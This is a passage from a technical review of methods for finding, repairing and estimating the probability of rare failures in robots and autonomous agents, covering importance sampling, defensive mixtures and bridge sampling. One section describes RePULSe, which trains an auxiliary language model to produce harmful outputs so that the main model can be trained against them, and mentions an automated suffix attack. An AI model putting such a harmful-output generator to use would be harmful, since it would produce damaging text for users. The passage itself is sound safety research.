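RADIUM's experiments add a third baseline, Learning to Collide, which searches for failures with black-box reinforcement learning. All methods used the same number of simulations, and the results are averages over four random seeds. On the tasks without cameras, the gradient-based version of RADIUM had lower failure rates than both gradient-descent methods, and the gradient-free version had lower failure rates than Learning to Collide. On the tasks with cameras, both versions reached low failure rates, and the gradient-based one was better on some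 tasks.

The comparison between the two versions isn't entirely fair, because only the gradient-based version used quenching, a final stretch of noise-free training. Quenching may account for part of that version's advantage, and the experiments can't separate its effect from the benefit of using gradients in sampling. The settings for the camera tasks are also unclear, because the appendix's table for them lists the search, drone and power-grid tasks instead.

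Dawson and colleagues measured each failure rate with 1,000 runs from the nominal model. If a policy never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling four seeds lowers this limit to about 0.075 per cent for the average policy. A test of this size can't show whether a repair has reduced very rare failures. The unrepaired vehicle in the 25-push example would get through 1,000 runs without a failure 97 per cent of the time, so it would look as safe as any repaired version. With the 100,000 runs that Dawson and Fan used, the limit is 0.003 per cent.

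When failures are common enough to show up in 1,000 runs, a tester can also collect them by rejection sampling, which means running the simulation normally and keeping the runs that fail. The highway policy that Dawson and colleagues tested on a real car failed in 4.4 per cent of simulated runs, so 1,000 ordinary runs would produce about 44 exact samples of its failures. Neither paper compares its repairs with repeated training on failures collected by rejection sampling. This comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from Markov chains and how much from refreshing the failures after each policy change.

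### Repairs on real robots

Dawson and colleagues repaired a policy for a one-tenth-scale car that must overtake two other vehicles. The policy combines a planned path, a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions and a neural network that steers and accelerates using images from a depth camera. They sampled failures and repaired the policy entirely in simulation, then tested the original and repaired policies on the real car under random conditions. Failures predicted in simulation also occurred on the track, and the repaired policy avoided a crash that the original didn't.

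| Test | Original policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 1,000 runs | 4.4% (95% interval 3.2–5.9%) | 0.6% (0.2–1.3%) |
| Real car, 20 runs | 25% (9–49%) | 5% (0.1–25%) |

In simulation, the repair clearly reduced the failure rate, by a factor of 7 with an interval of roughly 3 to 17. The paper's headline figure, a fivefold improvement on hardware, compares five failures with one. If the two policies were equally safe, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. The interval for the improvement factor runs from about 0.6, which would mean that the repair made the car worse, to about 39. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take roughly 50 runs per policy.

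The same 20 runs are evidence that either the simulator or the assumed distribution of conditions makes the original policy look safer than it is. If the real car failed as often as the simulated one, at 4.4 per cent, five or more failures in 20 runs would occur only about once in 700 experiments.

In simulation, the repaired highway policy drove less aggressively and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. That prevents collisions, but the task was to overtake. A failure rate alone can't distinguish a policy that overtakes more safely from one that rarely overtakes, so a tester should also report how often each policy completes its task.

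Dawson and Fan give two smaller demonstrations, without failure rates. In the first, three search robots and five hiding robots carried out planned routes in a real arena, and the repaired search pattern left fewer hiding places than the original. Planning these routes took 41 seconds. In the second, a robot arm that had knocked over a bottle with an uncertain centre of mass pushed it aside without tipping it after repair. The simulator modelled the bottle as a simple cylinder on a flat surface, which suggests that even a crude model can reveal a useful repair.

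### Worst cases, ordinary cases and mixtures

The standard alternative is adversarial training, which searches for the worst disturbance and trains against it. A talk by Fan (2023), *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling*, formulates this as choosing the design that minimises the maximum cost over disturbances, and describes the solution as an equilibrium between a designer and an adversary. At such an equilibrium, the design usually has to handle a mixture of disturbances. Training against one at a time tends to overcorrect and then swing back, as the full repairs did in the two-wall example. Dawson and colleagues argue that a varied population of failures reduces this problem, and that a policy trained on too narrow a set overfits to it.

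Training only on failures can make the policy worse on ordinary runs. In the two-wall example, fully minimising Dawson and Fan's average cost on the fixed failure sample gives a correction of c = 22, and the vehicle then hits the left wall in about 45 per cent of ordinary runs. Domain randomisation, which averages the cost over ordinary runs, gives c = 1.25, exactly the best correction. It works here because the pushes are symmetric and the cost rises steadily toward each wall, so even the cost of a safe run depends on which wall is nearer. If the cost stayed flat until the moment of failure, ordinary runs would contain almost no information.

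Dawson and Fan found that domain randomisation sometimes gave a lower average cost than their method. They attribute this to the easier conditions domain randomisation trains on, and suggest mixing sampled failures with ordinary cases. One would also expect this result because domain randomisation minimises the average cost directly, and it may still perform worse in rare cases.

The proportion of failures in the sample matters a great deal. In the example, a sample with equal numbers of failures and ordinary runs gives c = 7.7, and the vehicle fails about once in 630 runs, about 45 times as often as without any repair. With 1 per cent failures, c is 1.3, almost the optimum. The conflict is severe here because a constant correction can only reduce failures at one wall by increasing them at the other. A vehicle that measured its offset and steered back would reduce both kinds of failure, and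 the proportion would matter much less.

Recent work on learned systems usually mixes failures with ordinary training data. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for improving robot policies, creates new failure scenes by moving the robot and objects in an observed one. It then trains on equal numbers of original demonstrations and corrections so that the policy doesn't forget what it could already do. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) adds discovered failures to the original training data of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, and reports that retraining from scratch on the combined set works well. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) trains a robot hand with six kinds of joint fault. Kinds with lower recent success appear more often, but the overall share of faulty episodes stays fixed so that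 the hand keeps practising without faults. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) learns which groups of failures to train on, judging each choice by how much the model improves on separate validation data. It first discards any candidate failures that the current model already handles.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence that targeted failures are more useful than additional ordinary data. Its robots plan with a model that predicts what each action will do, such as whether an object will end up inside a box. When a prediction fails in the real world, the method roughly recreates the scene in simulation and generates 20 variations with Stein variational inference, which moves a set of samples toward likely regions while keeping them apart. The variations must preserve the relations between objects in the failed scene, and the method chooses actions whose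 outcomes the model is least sure of.

On a table-organising task, fine-tuning on these 20 examples raised success in simulation from 11 to 86 per cent over 300 trials. Adding 2,000 general examples to the original 40,000 raised it only to 16 per cent. Two other ways of generating targeted examples, random sampling and separate gradient searches, reached 53 and 45 per cent. The method repaired one observed failure without resampling afterwards, and it does not try to represent failures in proportion to their probability. Huang and colleagues also tested it on a real robot and found about 80 per cent success, with ten trials per setting. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between 44 and 97 per cent.

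### Training a language model against its own bad outputs

Language models have the same problem. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it during training. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs and so has fewer to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Their method, RePULSe, deliberately samples bad outputs and trains the model to make them less likely.

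For each prompt, the target for an output s is

$$\sigma(s) \propto p_\theta(s)\,e^{-\beta r(s)},$$

where p_θ(s) is the current model's probability for the output and r(s) is the score from a reward model. This is the softened target of Dorman and colleagues with a reward in place of a readability index. If β = 1, an output with reward −5 gains a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, over one with reward 5. RePULSe samples the target with a second language model, which it trains alongside the first, and then corrects the samples by reweighting.

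At each training step, the method adds the usual reinforcement learning gradient to one that lowers the probability of the bad samples. Since σ is a reweighted version of p_θ, the sum simplifies to

$$E_{s \sim p_\theta}\left[\left(r(s) - \frac{\alpha\,e^{-\beta r(s)}}{Z}\right)\nabla \log p_\theta(s)\right],$$

where α sets the strength of the repair and Z is the average of e^(−βr) over the model's outputs. On average, then, RePULSe does the same thing as ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls. Its advantage is in finding examples. With ordinary sampling, a penalty on an output that appears once in a million samples would almost never take effect.

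Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small, older language model, on one prompt with outputs of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

The larger tests used models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens, and 20,000 training prompts. They measured the share of outputs on new prompts that scored below a very low reward threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than its competitors, mainly where bad outputs were already rare, even though it updated the model only half as often to keep the number of samples equal. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that appends an optimised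 string of tokens to a prompt, but that test used only ten prompts. The same reward model was used to train and evaluate each language model, so both the training and the test would miss any bad output that the reward model scores well.

Zhao and colleagues tried some variations that are relevant to repairing other agents. A target based on the original model, which stays fixed during training, performed worse than one based on the current model. This is limited evidence, from a few trials, that outdated failures make repair less effective. A hard threshold on the reward also did worse, probably because it gives the second model no guidance when none of its samples crosses the threshold. Drawing the samples from the model under repair instead of a separate one made the trade-off worse.

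RePULSe's advantage depends on how close training is to convergence. With a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, training took longer to converge, and standard methods with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. If a model starts out with very few bad outputs, the second model may have too little to learn from, which would make the method hardest to use on the most carefully trained systems. The second model's purpose is to produce harmful text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

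The same idea applies to agents that use tools. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) runs the current policy in each round and collects the runs that violate at least one of several objectives. It then shows the policy its own failed run and asks for a better one. A separate checker scores the proposals and removes any that are still unsafe, invalid or too cautious, and the policy trains on the rest. Because the failures come from ordinary runs of the current policy, they are never out of date, but a failure that occurs once in a million runs will almost never be among them.

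## Fitting a proposal for an unbiased failure probability

After a repair, engineers want to know how often the new policy fails, and they can't work that out from a sample of failures alone. The failure distribution has density p(x)/P(fail) at a failing sequence x, so dividing p(x) by the value of that density at a single x would give P(fail). A Markov chain produces draws from the failure distribution but doesn't compute its density. However, a tester can fit a density to the draws and compute the fitted density at any sequence.

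### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal distribution with density q(x) instead of the nominal model. It corrects for the change with the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), so a sequence that is twice as likely under q as in ordinary operation counts half. From n independent runs, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

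The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals P(fail):

$$E_q\left[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right] = \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,dx$$
$$= \int p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,dx = P(\text{fail}).$$

The proposal q cancels only if q(x) > 0 for every failure that the nominal model can produce. Any q that meets this condition gives an unbiased estimate if the tester fixes it before drawing the runs.

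The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies. The relative variance of one run is

$$V = \frac{E_q\left[w(x)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right]}{P(\text{fail})^2} - 1,$$

and n runs give a relative error of √(V/n). In plain simulation every weight is 1 and V is about 1/P(fail). For a failure probability of one in a million, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* calculates that an error of 1 per cent takes 10¹⁰ runs.

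The perfect proposal is the failure distribution. Every draw then fails and has weight p(x) / (p(x)/P(fail)) = P(fail), so V is zero and a single run gives the exact answer. But computing that weight requires P(fail), the number we want. In practice, we look for a density that resembles the failure distribution and has a known formula.

### The two-stage recipe

Chains make the resemblance possible:

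1. Run Markov chains on the failure distribution, or on a softened target whose safe draws the tester discards.
2. Fit a density q to the sampled failures.
3. Freeze q.
4. Draw fresh, independent runs from q and simulate them.
5. Average the weights of the failing runs, counting safe runs as zero, and compute the error from the spread.

The usual fit minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p(x|fail) − log q(x) over the failure distribution. The first term doesn't depend on q, so the best q gives the sampled failures the highest average log density, which is maximum-likelihood fitting. A density close to zero at any sampled failure makes the divergence large, which pushes q to cover all of them. The reverse divergence averages over q instead, so q can leave out a whole failure mode with little penalty.

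In the 25-push example, suppose the tester keeps the pushes independent with standard deviation 1 and changes only their average. The fit gives 0.845, but 0.8, the push in the most likely failure, makes the arithmetic simpler. The sums then average 20 and half the runs fail. The weight of a run depends only on its sum S:

$$w = e^{8 - 0.8S}.$$

A run that just reaches the wall has weight 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, and one with a sum of 25 has weight 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. The relative variance is

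$$V = \frac{e^{16}\,\Phi(-8)}{\Phi(-4)^2} - 1 = 4.5,$$

so about 450 runs reach an error of 10 per cent, against 3.2 million for plain simulation. The fitted value of 0.845 also gives 4.5. Choosing the average push to minimise V directly gives 0.824 and a V of 4.47, hardly an improvement. Chan, Glynn and Kroese (2011), in *A Comparison of Cross-Entropy and Variance Minimization Strategies*, likewise found that the two criteria gave the same proposal parameters in the cases they studied.

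Fitting the proposal more closely to the failing runs can make the estimate worse. If the tester also fits the narrow spread of the sums among failing runs (a variance of 1.2 instead of 25), the proposal's density falls off much faster than the nominal density for large sums, and the weights there grow without limit. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance is infinite. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an infinite variance. The tester would probably not notice, because over sums up to 25, which include 99 per cent of failures, the relative variance is about 0.7, and the narrow proposal would appear better than the simple one. To keep the variance finite, a normal proposal needs more than half the nominal variance in every direction.

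### What a poor chain costs

The proof of unbiasedness doesn't depend on how q was obtained. Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2011), in *An Importance Sampling Method Based on a One-Step Look-Ahead Density*, stress that their estimate is unbiased even if the first-stage samples are correlated or don't follow the failure distribution exactly. A poor chain gives a poor q, which increases V.

For example, suppose the tester fits a separate average for each of the 25 pushes, using m independent failures. The fitted averages contain random errors in the 24 directions that don't affect the sum, and these errors multiply the average squared weight by about e^(24/m). V is 4.6 with 1,000 failures, 6.0 with 100, and about 60 with 10. In a run with 2,500 pushes, a fit to 100 failures would multiply the average squared weight by about e²⁵, or 7 × 10¹⁰. Long runs therefore need either a proposal with few fitted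 parameters or very many failures to fit.

It is tempting to save simulator runs by weighting the chain's own failures. But the chain draws from the failure distribution, and the weight p/q is correct only for draws from q. The average weight over the failure distribution is

$$\int \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}}{P(\text{fail})}\;\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx = P(\text{fail})\,(1+V),$$

which in the example is 5.5 times too high. (Other formulas do extract the probability from the chain's states, with different risks.) Refitting q to the second-stage runs and then recomputing their weights also breaks the proof, because q is no longer fixed when the runs are drawn. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, notes that tuning a proposal on a trial sample causes some bias, particularly for flexible families of proposals.

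If the proposal is adapted in rounds and each run keeps the weight from the proposal that generated it, every round gives an unbiased estimate, and these estimates are uncorrelated. Later estimates are usually more accurate because their proposals are better. Owen and Zhou, in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, recommend weighting round k in proportion to √k, which avoids estimating the variances. If the variance of round k is proportional to k^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 9/8 the variance of the best possible weighting.

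### The wall that the proposal never reaches

Adding the left wall at −22.5 raises the failure probability to 3.51 × 10⁻⁵. If all the chains start on the right and stay there, as chains tend to do when the failure modes are separate, the fitted proposal is the same as before, with an average push of 0.8.

This proposal is positive everywhere, so the estimate is still unbiased. But a run from it reaches the left wall with probability 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so even 10¹⁵ runs would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a left-wall failure. Such a run would have a weight of at least 2 × 10¹¹, and the estimate's expected value is correct only because it includes these weights, which are practically unobservable.

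In practice, a tester sees an estimate near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. After 450 runs the reported error is about 10 per cent, roughly the size of the shortfall. After 45,000 runs the reported error is 1 per cent, but the estimate is still 9.7 per cent too low. The reported error is too small because the tester computes a relative variance of 4.5 from the observed weights, while the true value is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the shortfall, because the repeats would agree with one another.

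Even when fitted to a perfect sample of failures, a proposal can miss some of them if its family is too simple. With both walls properly represented in the sample, the average push is 0.67. A normal density centred there with unit spread still reaches the left wall only about twice in 10¹⁵ runs.

A two-part proposal solves the problem, with half the runs using an average push of 0.8 and the other half −0.9. Each run's weight must use the density of the whole mixture, whichever part produced the run. V falls to 8.1, so about 800 runs are enough for an error of 10 per cent.

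The two parts of the proposal don't need the correct proportions. Sampling the right wall 90 per cent of the time, close to its real share, lowers V only to 4.6, and sampling it 99 per cent of the time raises V to 9.3. Pooled chains that put half their failures at each wall are therefore usable as a proposal, although they would badly mislead a diagnosis. Weighting the failures also recovers the correct split between the walls. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes equal shares as the choice that minimises the worst-case regret, though a conservative one when there are many parts, and shows how to optimise the shares instead.

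A tester who tries several proposals and keeps the one with the smallest reported error will make the problem worse. Here the reported V is 4.5 for the right-wall proposal and 8.1 for the equal two-part proposal, so the tester would choose the right-wall proposal, which misses a wall.

### Mixing in the nominal model

Hesterberg's safeguard, the defensive mixture, draws a fraction λ of the runs from the nominal model:

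$$q(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,q_0(x).$$

Since q is never below λp, no weight can exceed 1/λ, and V is at most about 1/λ times its value under plain simulation, however bad q₀ is. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems.

The safeguard raises V only slightly when q₀ is good. If q₀ were exactly the failure distribution, Botev and colleagues show that V would be about λ/(1 − λ) for a rare failure, or 0.11 at λ = 0.1. In the one-wall example, the safeguard raises V from 4.5 to 5.1.

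When there are two walls and q₀ covers only the right one, the safeguard lowers V from 2 × 10¹⁵ to about 28,000. That is almost the same V as plain simulation gives, because only the nominal runs can reach the left wall.

| Proposal for the two-wall example | True V | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model (plain simulation) | 28,500 | 2.9 million |
| Average push 0.8 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
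| Average push 0.8, with 10% nominal runs | 28,000 | 2.8 million |
| Half 0.8, half −0.9 | 8.1 | 810 |
| 90% 0.8, 10% −0.9 | 4.6 | 460 |

When 10 per cent of runs are drawn from the nominal distribution, a left-wall failure appears about once in 2.9 million simulations. Until one appears, the estimate stays near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the reported error looks as small as before. The mixture limits the true variance, but a tester with a few thousand runs gets no warning that the estimate omits these failures.

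### Two ways to build the density

*Improved cross-entropy method for estimation* (Chan and Kroese, 2011) applies the recipe with a simple family of densities. The older cross-entropy method refits its proposal in stages and reweights its samples at each stage. When the vectors are long, a few samples get nearly all the weight, and the fit becomes unreliable. Chan and Kroese instead draw samples from the failure distribution with a Gibbs sampler and fit q once to the unweighted samples.

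They compare the two methods on coins that each land heads with probability 0.1. The probability of at least 30 heads in 50 tosses is 6.21 × 10⁻¹⁸. To estimate it, the older method used four times as many samples for fitting as the newer one, and its final estimate had about 20 per cent more variance. For at least 48 heads in 80 tosses, the variance of its estimate was more than 100 times larger.

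Their main test is estimating the probability that a bank suffers a large loss because many borrowers default together. With 1,000 borrowers, the model has 1,002 random inputs, but the proposal has only five adjustable numbers. Four describe the two inputs that affect every borrower, and the fifth is a mean shared by all the individual risks. Asymptotic theory for the model shows that the two common inputs largely determine whether a large loss occurs. They fitted the proposal to samples from five Markov chains of 1,000 steps each, then used 50,000 runs to estimate a probability of 2.28 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.9 per cent. Plain simulation would need about 5 × 10¹² runs for the same accuracy. Someone testing an autonomous agent usually has no comparable theory to show which inputs matter.

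Botev and colleagues avoid choosing a family. Their method, Markov chain importance sampling, uses the chain's own transition density κ(y|x), the density of moving from x to y in one step. The proposal averages it over the m first-stage states:

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\kappa(y \mid X_i).$$

A draw from q is one step of the chain from a randomly chosen state. If the states were exact draws from the failure distribution, the step would preserve that distribution, and q would approach it as m grew. The method needs a chain whose transition density has a known formula, such as a Gibbs sampler. If κ doesn't reach every failure, mixing the nominal model into q restores coverage.

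They tested it on a network of 20 nodes and 30 links, where each link fails independently with probability ε, to estimate the probability that two given nodes lose contact. With ε = 0.001, only 20 first-stage states and 10,000 second-stage runs gave an estimate of 1.98 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 1.0 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the older cross-entropy method. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the estimate was 1.98 × 10⁻²¹ and the relative error was 1.2 per cent. Because half the runs came from the nominal model, the smallest possible error with 10,000 runs is 1 per cent, by the formula above.

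The network's structure probably explains the gap between the methods. Each node has three links, and the network has two equally likely failure modes, one for each of the two nodes that can lose all three. Each mode has probability ε³, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cross-entropy proposal has one parameter per link, so it has to make all six links more likely to fail at once, while an average over chain states can cover each mode separately.

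This is hard to copy with a black-box simulator. The Gibbs step requires knowing how far each disturbance can change, with the others held fixed, before the run stops failing. Computing q(y) for one new run would require searching for that boundary for nearly every combination of state and entry, which is up to 500 searches with 20 states and 25 pushes. Botev and colleagues also leave open how the precision depends on the first-stage chain's convergence speed, and so how to divide the computing time between the stages.

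### Proposals that react to the state of the run

Changing every random input in a long run is wasteful. If the vehicle received 250 pushes but only the last 25 affected its final position, shifting all 250 by 0.8 instead of only those 25 would multiply the average squared weight by e¹⁴⁴. *On the Choice of Alternative Measures in Importance Sampling with Markov Chains* describes the general problem that, over a long enough run, the weight is close to zero with probability close to one, even though its average is always one.

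A state-dependent proposal q(x|s) draws each disturbance x from a distribution that depends on the current state s of the simulation. In the two-wall example, it could push right when the running sum is positive and left when it is negative, so one proposal would reach both walls. The exact sampler from dynamic programming is the perfect proposal of this type. *Efficient Rare-event Simulation for Perpetuities* (2012) gives a case where the natural state-independent proposal is inefficient and proves that state-dependent ones work. *Automated State-Dependent Importance Sampling for Markov Jump Processes* fits such proposals to samples from the zero-variance distribution, for queues and chemical reactions.

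For autonomous agents, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* introduces a method called SPAIS. Two small neural networks take the current state and return the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The simulator's own transition probabilities cancel in the weight, which leaves a product over the time steps:

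$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

SPAIS trains the networks with Markov chains that each hold one run. For each chain, the proposal generates a complete new run, which the chain accepts with probability min(1, w̃′/w̃). Here w̃ is the current run's importance weight times a softened failure weight, and w̃′ is the same product for the new run. SPAIS then takes a gradient step on the networks to raise the log density of the runs the chains hold, and the cycle repeats.

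The paper compares SPAIS with plain simulation, with a cross-entropy method that uses the same proposal at every step, and with PG-AIS, which trains its proposal by reinforcement learning. Each method had 50,000 simulations per trial. The last four columns give the average absolute relative error over ten trials.

| Agent | Failure probability | Random inputs | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
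|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum experiment shows the same problem as the missed wall. The cross-entropy proposal learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates were 54 per cent too low on average, with a spread of just 5 percentage points between trials. SPAIS sampled falls in both directions and was 4 per cent too low. That gap could be an error in the reference value, which comes from ten million plain runs. Those runs would contain about 196 pendulum failures, which gives an error of about 7 per cent.

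SPAIS pools the weighted runs from every training round instead of freezing the proposal before estimating. Each run keeps the weight computed under the proposal that generated it, so the estimate remains unbiased. However, the networks start out imitating the nominal model, so an early failure has a weight near 1. In a pool of 50,000 runs, one such failure would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, roughly doubling it for the pendulum. An early failure is unlikely in any one trial, but Owen and Zhou's rule would reduce its effect by giving the early rounds less influence.

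### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

The usual error estimate fails in the two-wall example because it relies on the weights that happened to occur. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that is valid for any number of runs. They use a defensive mixture, so every weight is at most W = 1/λ. With probability at least 1 − β,

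$$P(\text{fail}) \le \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, not divided by P(fail)² as V is. The last term allows for failures with large weights that no run has reached yet, so the limit holds even if the proposal misses a wall.

That term is large for rare failures. With 10 per cent nominal runs and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 86/n. After 450 runs of the two-wall example, the tester can guarantee only that the vehicle fails in less than about 19 per cent of runs. With a proposal that is half nominal and half two-part, a limit of twice the true probability takes about 500,000 runs, while plain simulation with a standard binomial limit needs about 170,000. Importance sampling needs fewer runs than plain simulation when the tester wants a tight limit. A limit within 5 per cent of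 the true probability takes about 11 million runs, compared with 31 million for plain simulation.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the limit on failures that are far more common. Their random input is the system's starting state, and they find the dangerous region with a statistical model of where failures occur rather than a Markov chain. For a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs with 15 per cent of the draws aimed at that region gave a limit of 0.0138 at 99.9999 per cent confidence. The binomial limit from a million plain runs was 0.0143.

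In a braking test with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the limit and the true probability shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial limit. Dietrich and colleagues derive the faster rate for a perfect proposal with no variance. A defensive mixture always has some variance because its nominal runs rarely fail, so with enough runs the square-root term dominates and the rate returns to 1/√n.

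## Estimating the failure probability from the chains themselves

A fitted proposal needs a second round of simulator runs. Several methods instead estimate the failure probability from the many thousands of runs the chains have already made. Most of these methods are consistent but not unbiased, meaning their estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, but the average estimate at a fixed sample size can be wrong. A regulator who pools a hundred small studies of a vehicle would therefore reduce their random error but not any bias they share.

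### Ratios of normalising constants

Let Z(β) be the total mass of the barrier target p(x)e^(−βD(x)), where D is the distance to failure. At β = 0 the target is the nominal model, so Z(0) = 1. The factor e^(−βD(x)) is 1 for failing runs, so the share of draws that fail at strength β is P(fail)/Z(β). A tester can estimate this share from a chain's states and multiply it by Z(β) to estimate the failure probability. The remaining task is to find Z(β).

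The obvious estimate is the average of e^(−βD) over ordinary runs. In the 25-push example with β = 0.5, the true value is 9.96 × 10⁻⁴, and most of it comes from the few runs whose pushes sum to about 12. The average over 2,000 ordinary runs has a relative error of 24 per cent.

Bridge sampling uses draws from both targets. It picks a third density ρ_B that lies between the unscaled densities ρ₁ and ρ₂, and computes

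$$\frac{Z_2}{Z_1} = \frac{E_1[\rho_B(x)/\rho_1(x)]}{E_2[\rho_B(x)/\rho_2(x)]}.$$

The numerator equals Z_B/Z₁ and the denominator equals Z_B/Z₂, so the bridge's own constant cancels. The geometric bridge is √(ρ₁ρ₂). For two barriers of strengths β₁ and β₂, it is the barrier of average strength, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{Z(\beta_2)}{Z(\beta_1)} = \frac{E_1\left[e^{-(\beta_2-\beta_1)D/2}\right]}{E_2\left[e^{(\beta_2-\beta_1)D/2}\right]}.$$

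With 1,000 independent draws from each side, the error in the example falls to 8 per cent. The error depends on how much the two targets overlap, which the Bhattacharyya coefficient G measures. G is the integral of the square root of the product of the two normalised densities, so it is 1 if the targets are identical and 0 if they have no runs in common. The relative mean-square error of one ratio is about (2/N)(1/G² − 1), where N is the number of draws from each side.

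Distant targets barely overlap, so the tester puts others in between and multiplies the ratios:

$$P(\text{fail}) = \frac{Z(\beta_1)}{Z(0)} \times \cdots \times \frac{Z(\beta_K)}{Z(\beta_{K-1})} \times (\text{share that fails at } \beta_K).$$

With strengths 0.5 and 1, the example gives 9.96 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.120 × 0.265 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues build this ladder automatically. They reweight, resample and move a population of N sequences in stages, as sequential Monte Carlo does, with T Hamiltonian steps per member at each stage. Their method adds the following steps:

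1. Before resampling, raise β as far as possible while the average of e^(−ΔβD) over the population stays at or above a fraction α. Make a smaller rise if the failing share would otherwise overshoot a chosen level s.
2. After the Hamiltonian steps, train a normalising flow on the population.
3. Estimate the ratio of the new constant to the old one with the geometric bridge.
4. Stop when a share s of the population fails, and multiply the product of ratios by that share.

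Sinha and colleagues used α = 0.3, so each stage cuts the total mass to about 30 per cent of its previous value. In the 25-push example, eight stages reduce it to 0.3⁸ = 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, and 48 per cent of the draws at the last stage fail. The barrier strength rises slowly at first and then faster, from 0.063 after one stage to 0.40 after five and 1.5 after eight.

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network. Each stage has its own flow, trained to turn that stage's population into something close to standard normal noise, so neighbouring populations overlap far more after the mapping. At low β in the example, subtracting β from every push would do the same. An invertible map doesn't change a normalising constant as long as the formula accounts for how the map stretches volume. The Hamiltonian steps also take place in the flow's coordinates. Like a poor gradient, a badly trained flow slows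 the chain without changing what it samples.

Training the flow takes no simulator runs, but the warped bridge needs two extra runs per member and stage. The total for N members and K stages is N(1 + KT) + 2KN runs. With 1,000 members, T = 8 and eight stages, that is 81,000 runs, compared with 65,000 without flows.

The guarantee holds for large populations whose chains have mixed well. If every 1/G² is at most D̄, the relative mean-square error is at most about 2KD̄/N. K grows with the logarithm of 1/P(fail), so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that logarithm, whereas plain simulation needs runs in proportion to 1/P(fail). In the example without flows, the full error formula gives a relative mean-square error of 4.8/N, so the relative root-mean-square error is 7 per cent for 1,000 members. Plain simulation with the same number of runs, 65,000, has an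 error of 70 per cent.

The proof treats the last factor as independent of the ratios, although the algorithm counts the failing share on the same runs that enter the last bridge. Including that correlation raises 4.8 to about 5.4, which hardly matters here. More seriously, the estimate is consistent but not unbiased, because it divides one average by another and picks β from the same runs. The error formula also covers only the regions that the population has reached. In the two-wall example, 1,000 initial draws usually miss the software fault. If the population never reaches it, the estimate is close to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the true 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, and the reported error stays small.

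### Four systems and their failure rates

Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain simulation, adaptive multilevel splitting, and their own ladder without flows. For each problem, every method used the same number of runs, between 71,000 and 111,000. The table gives the square root of the relative mean-square error over ten trials.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Ladder without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
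|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners of a plane | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
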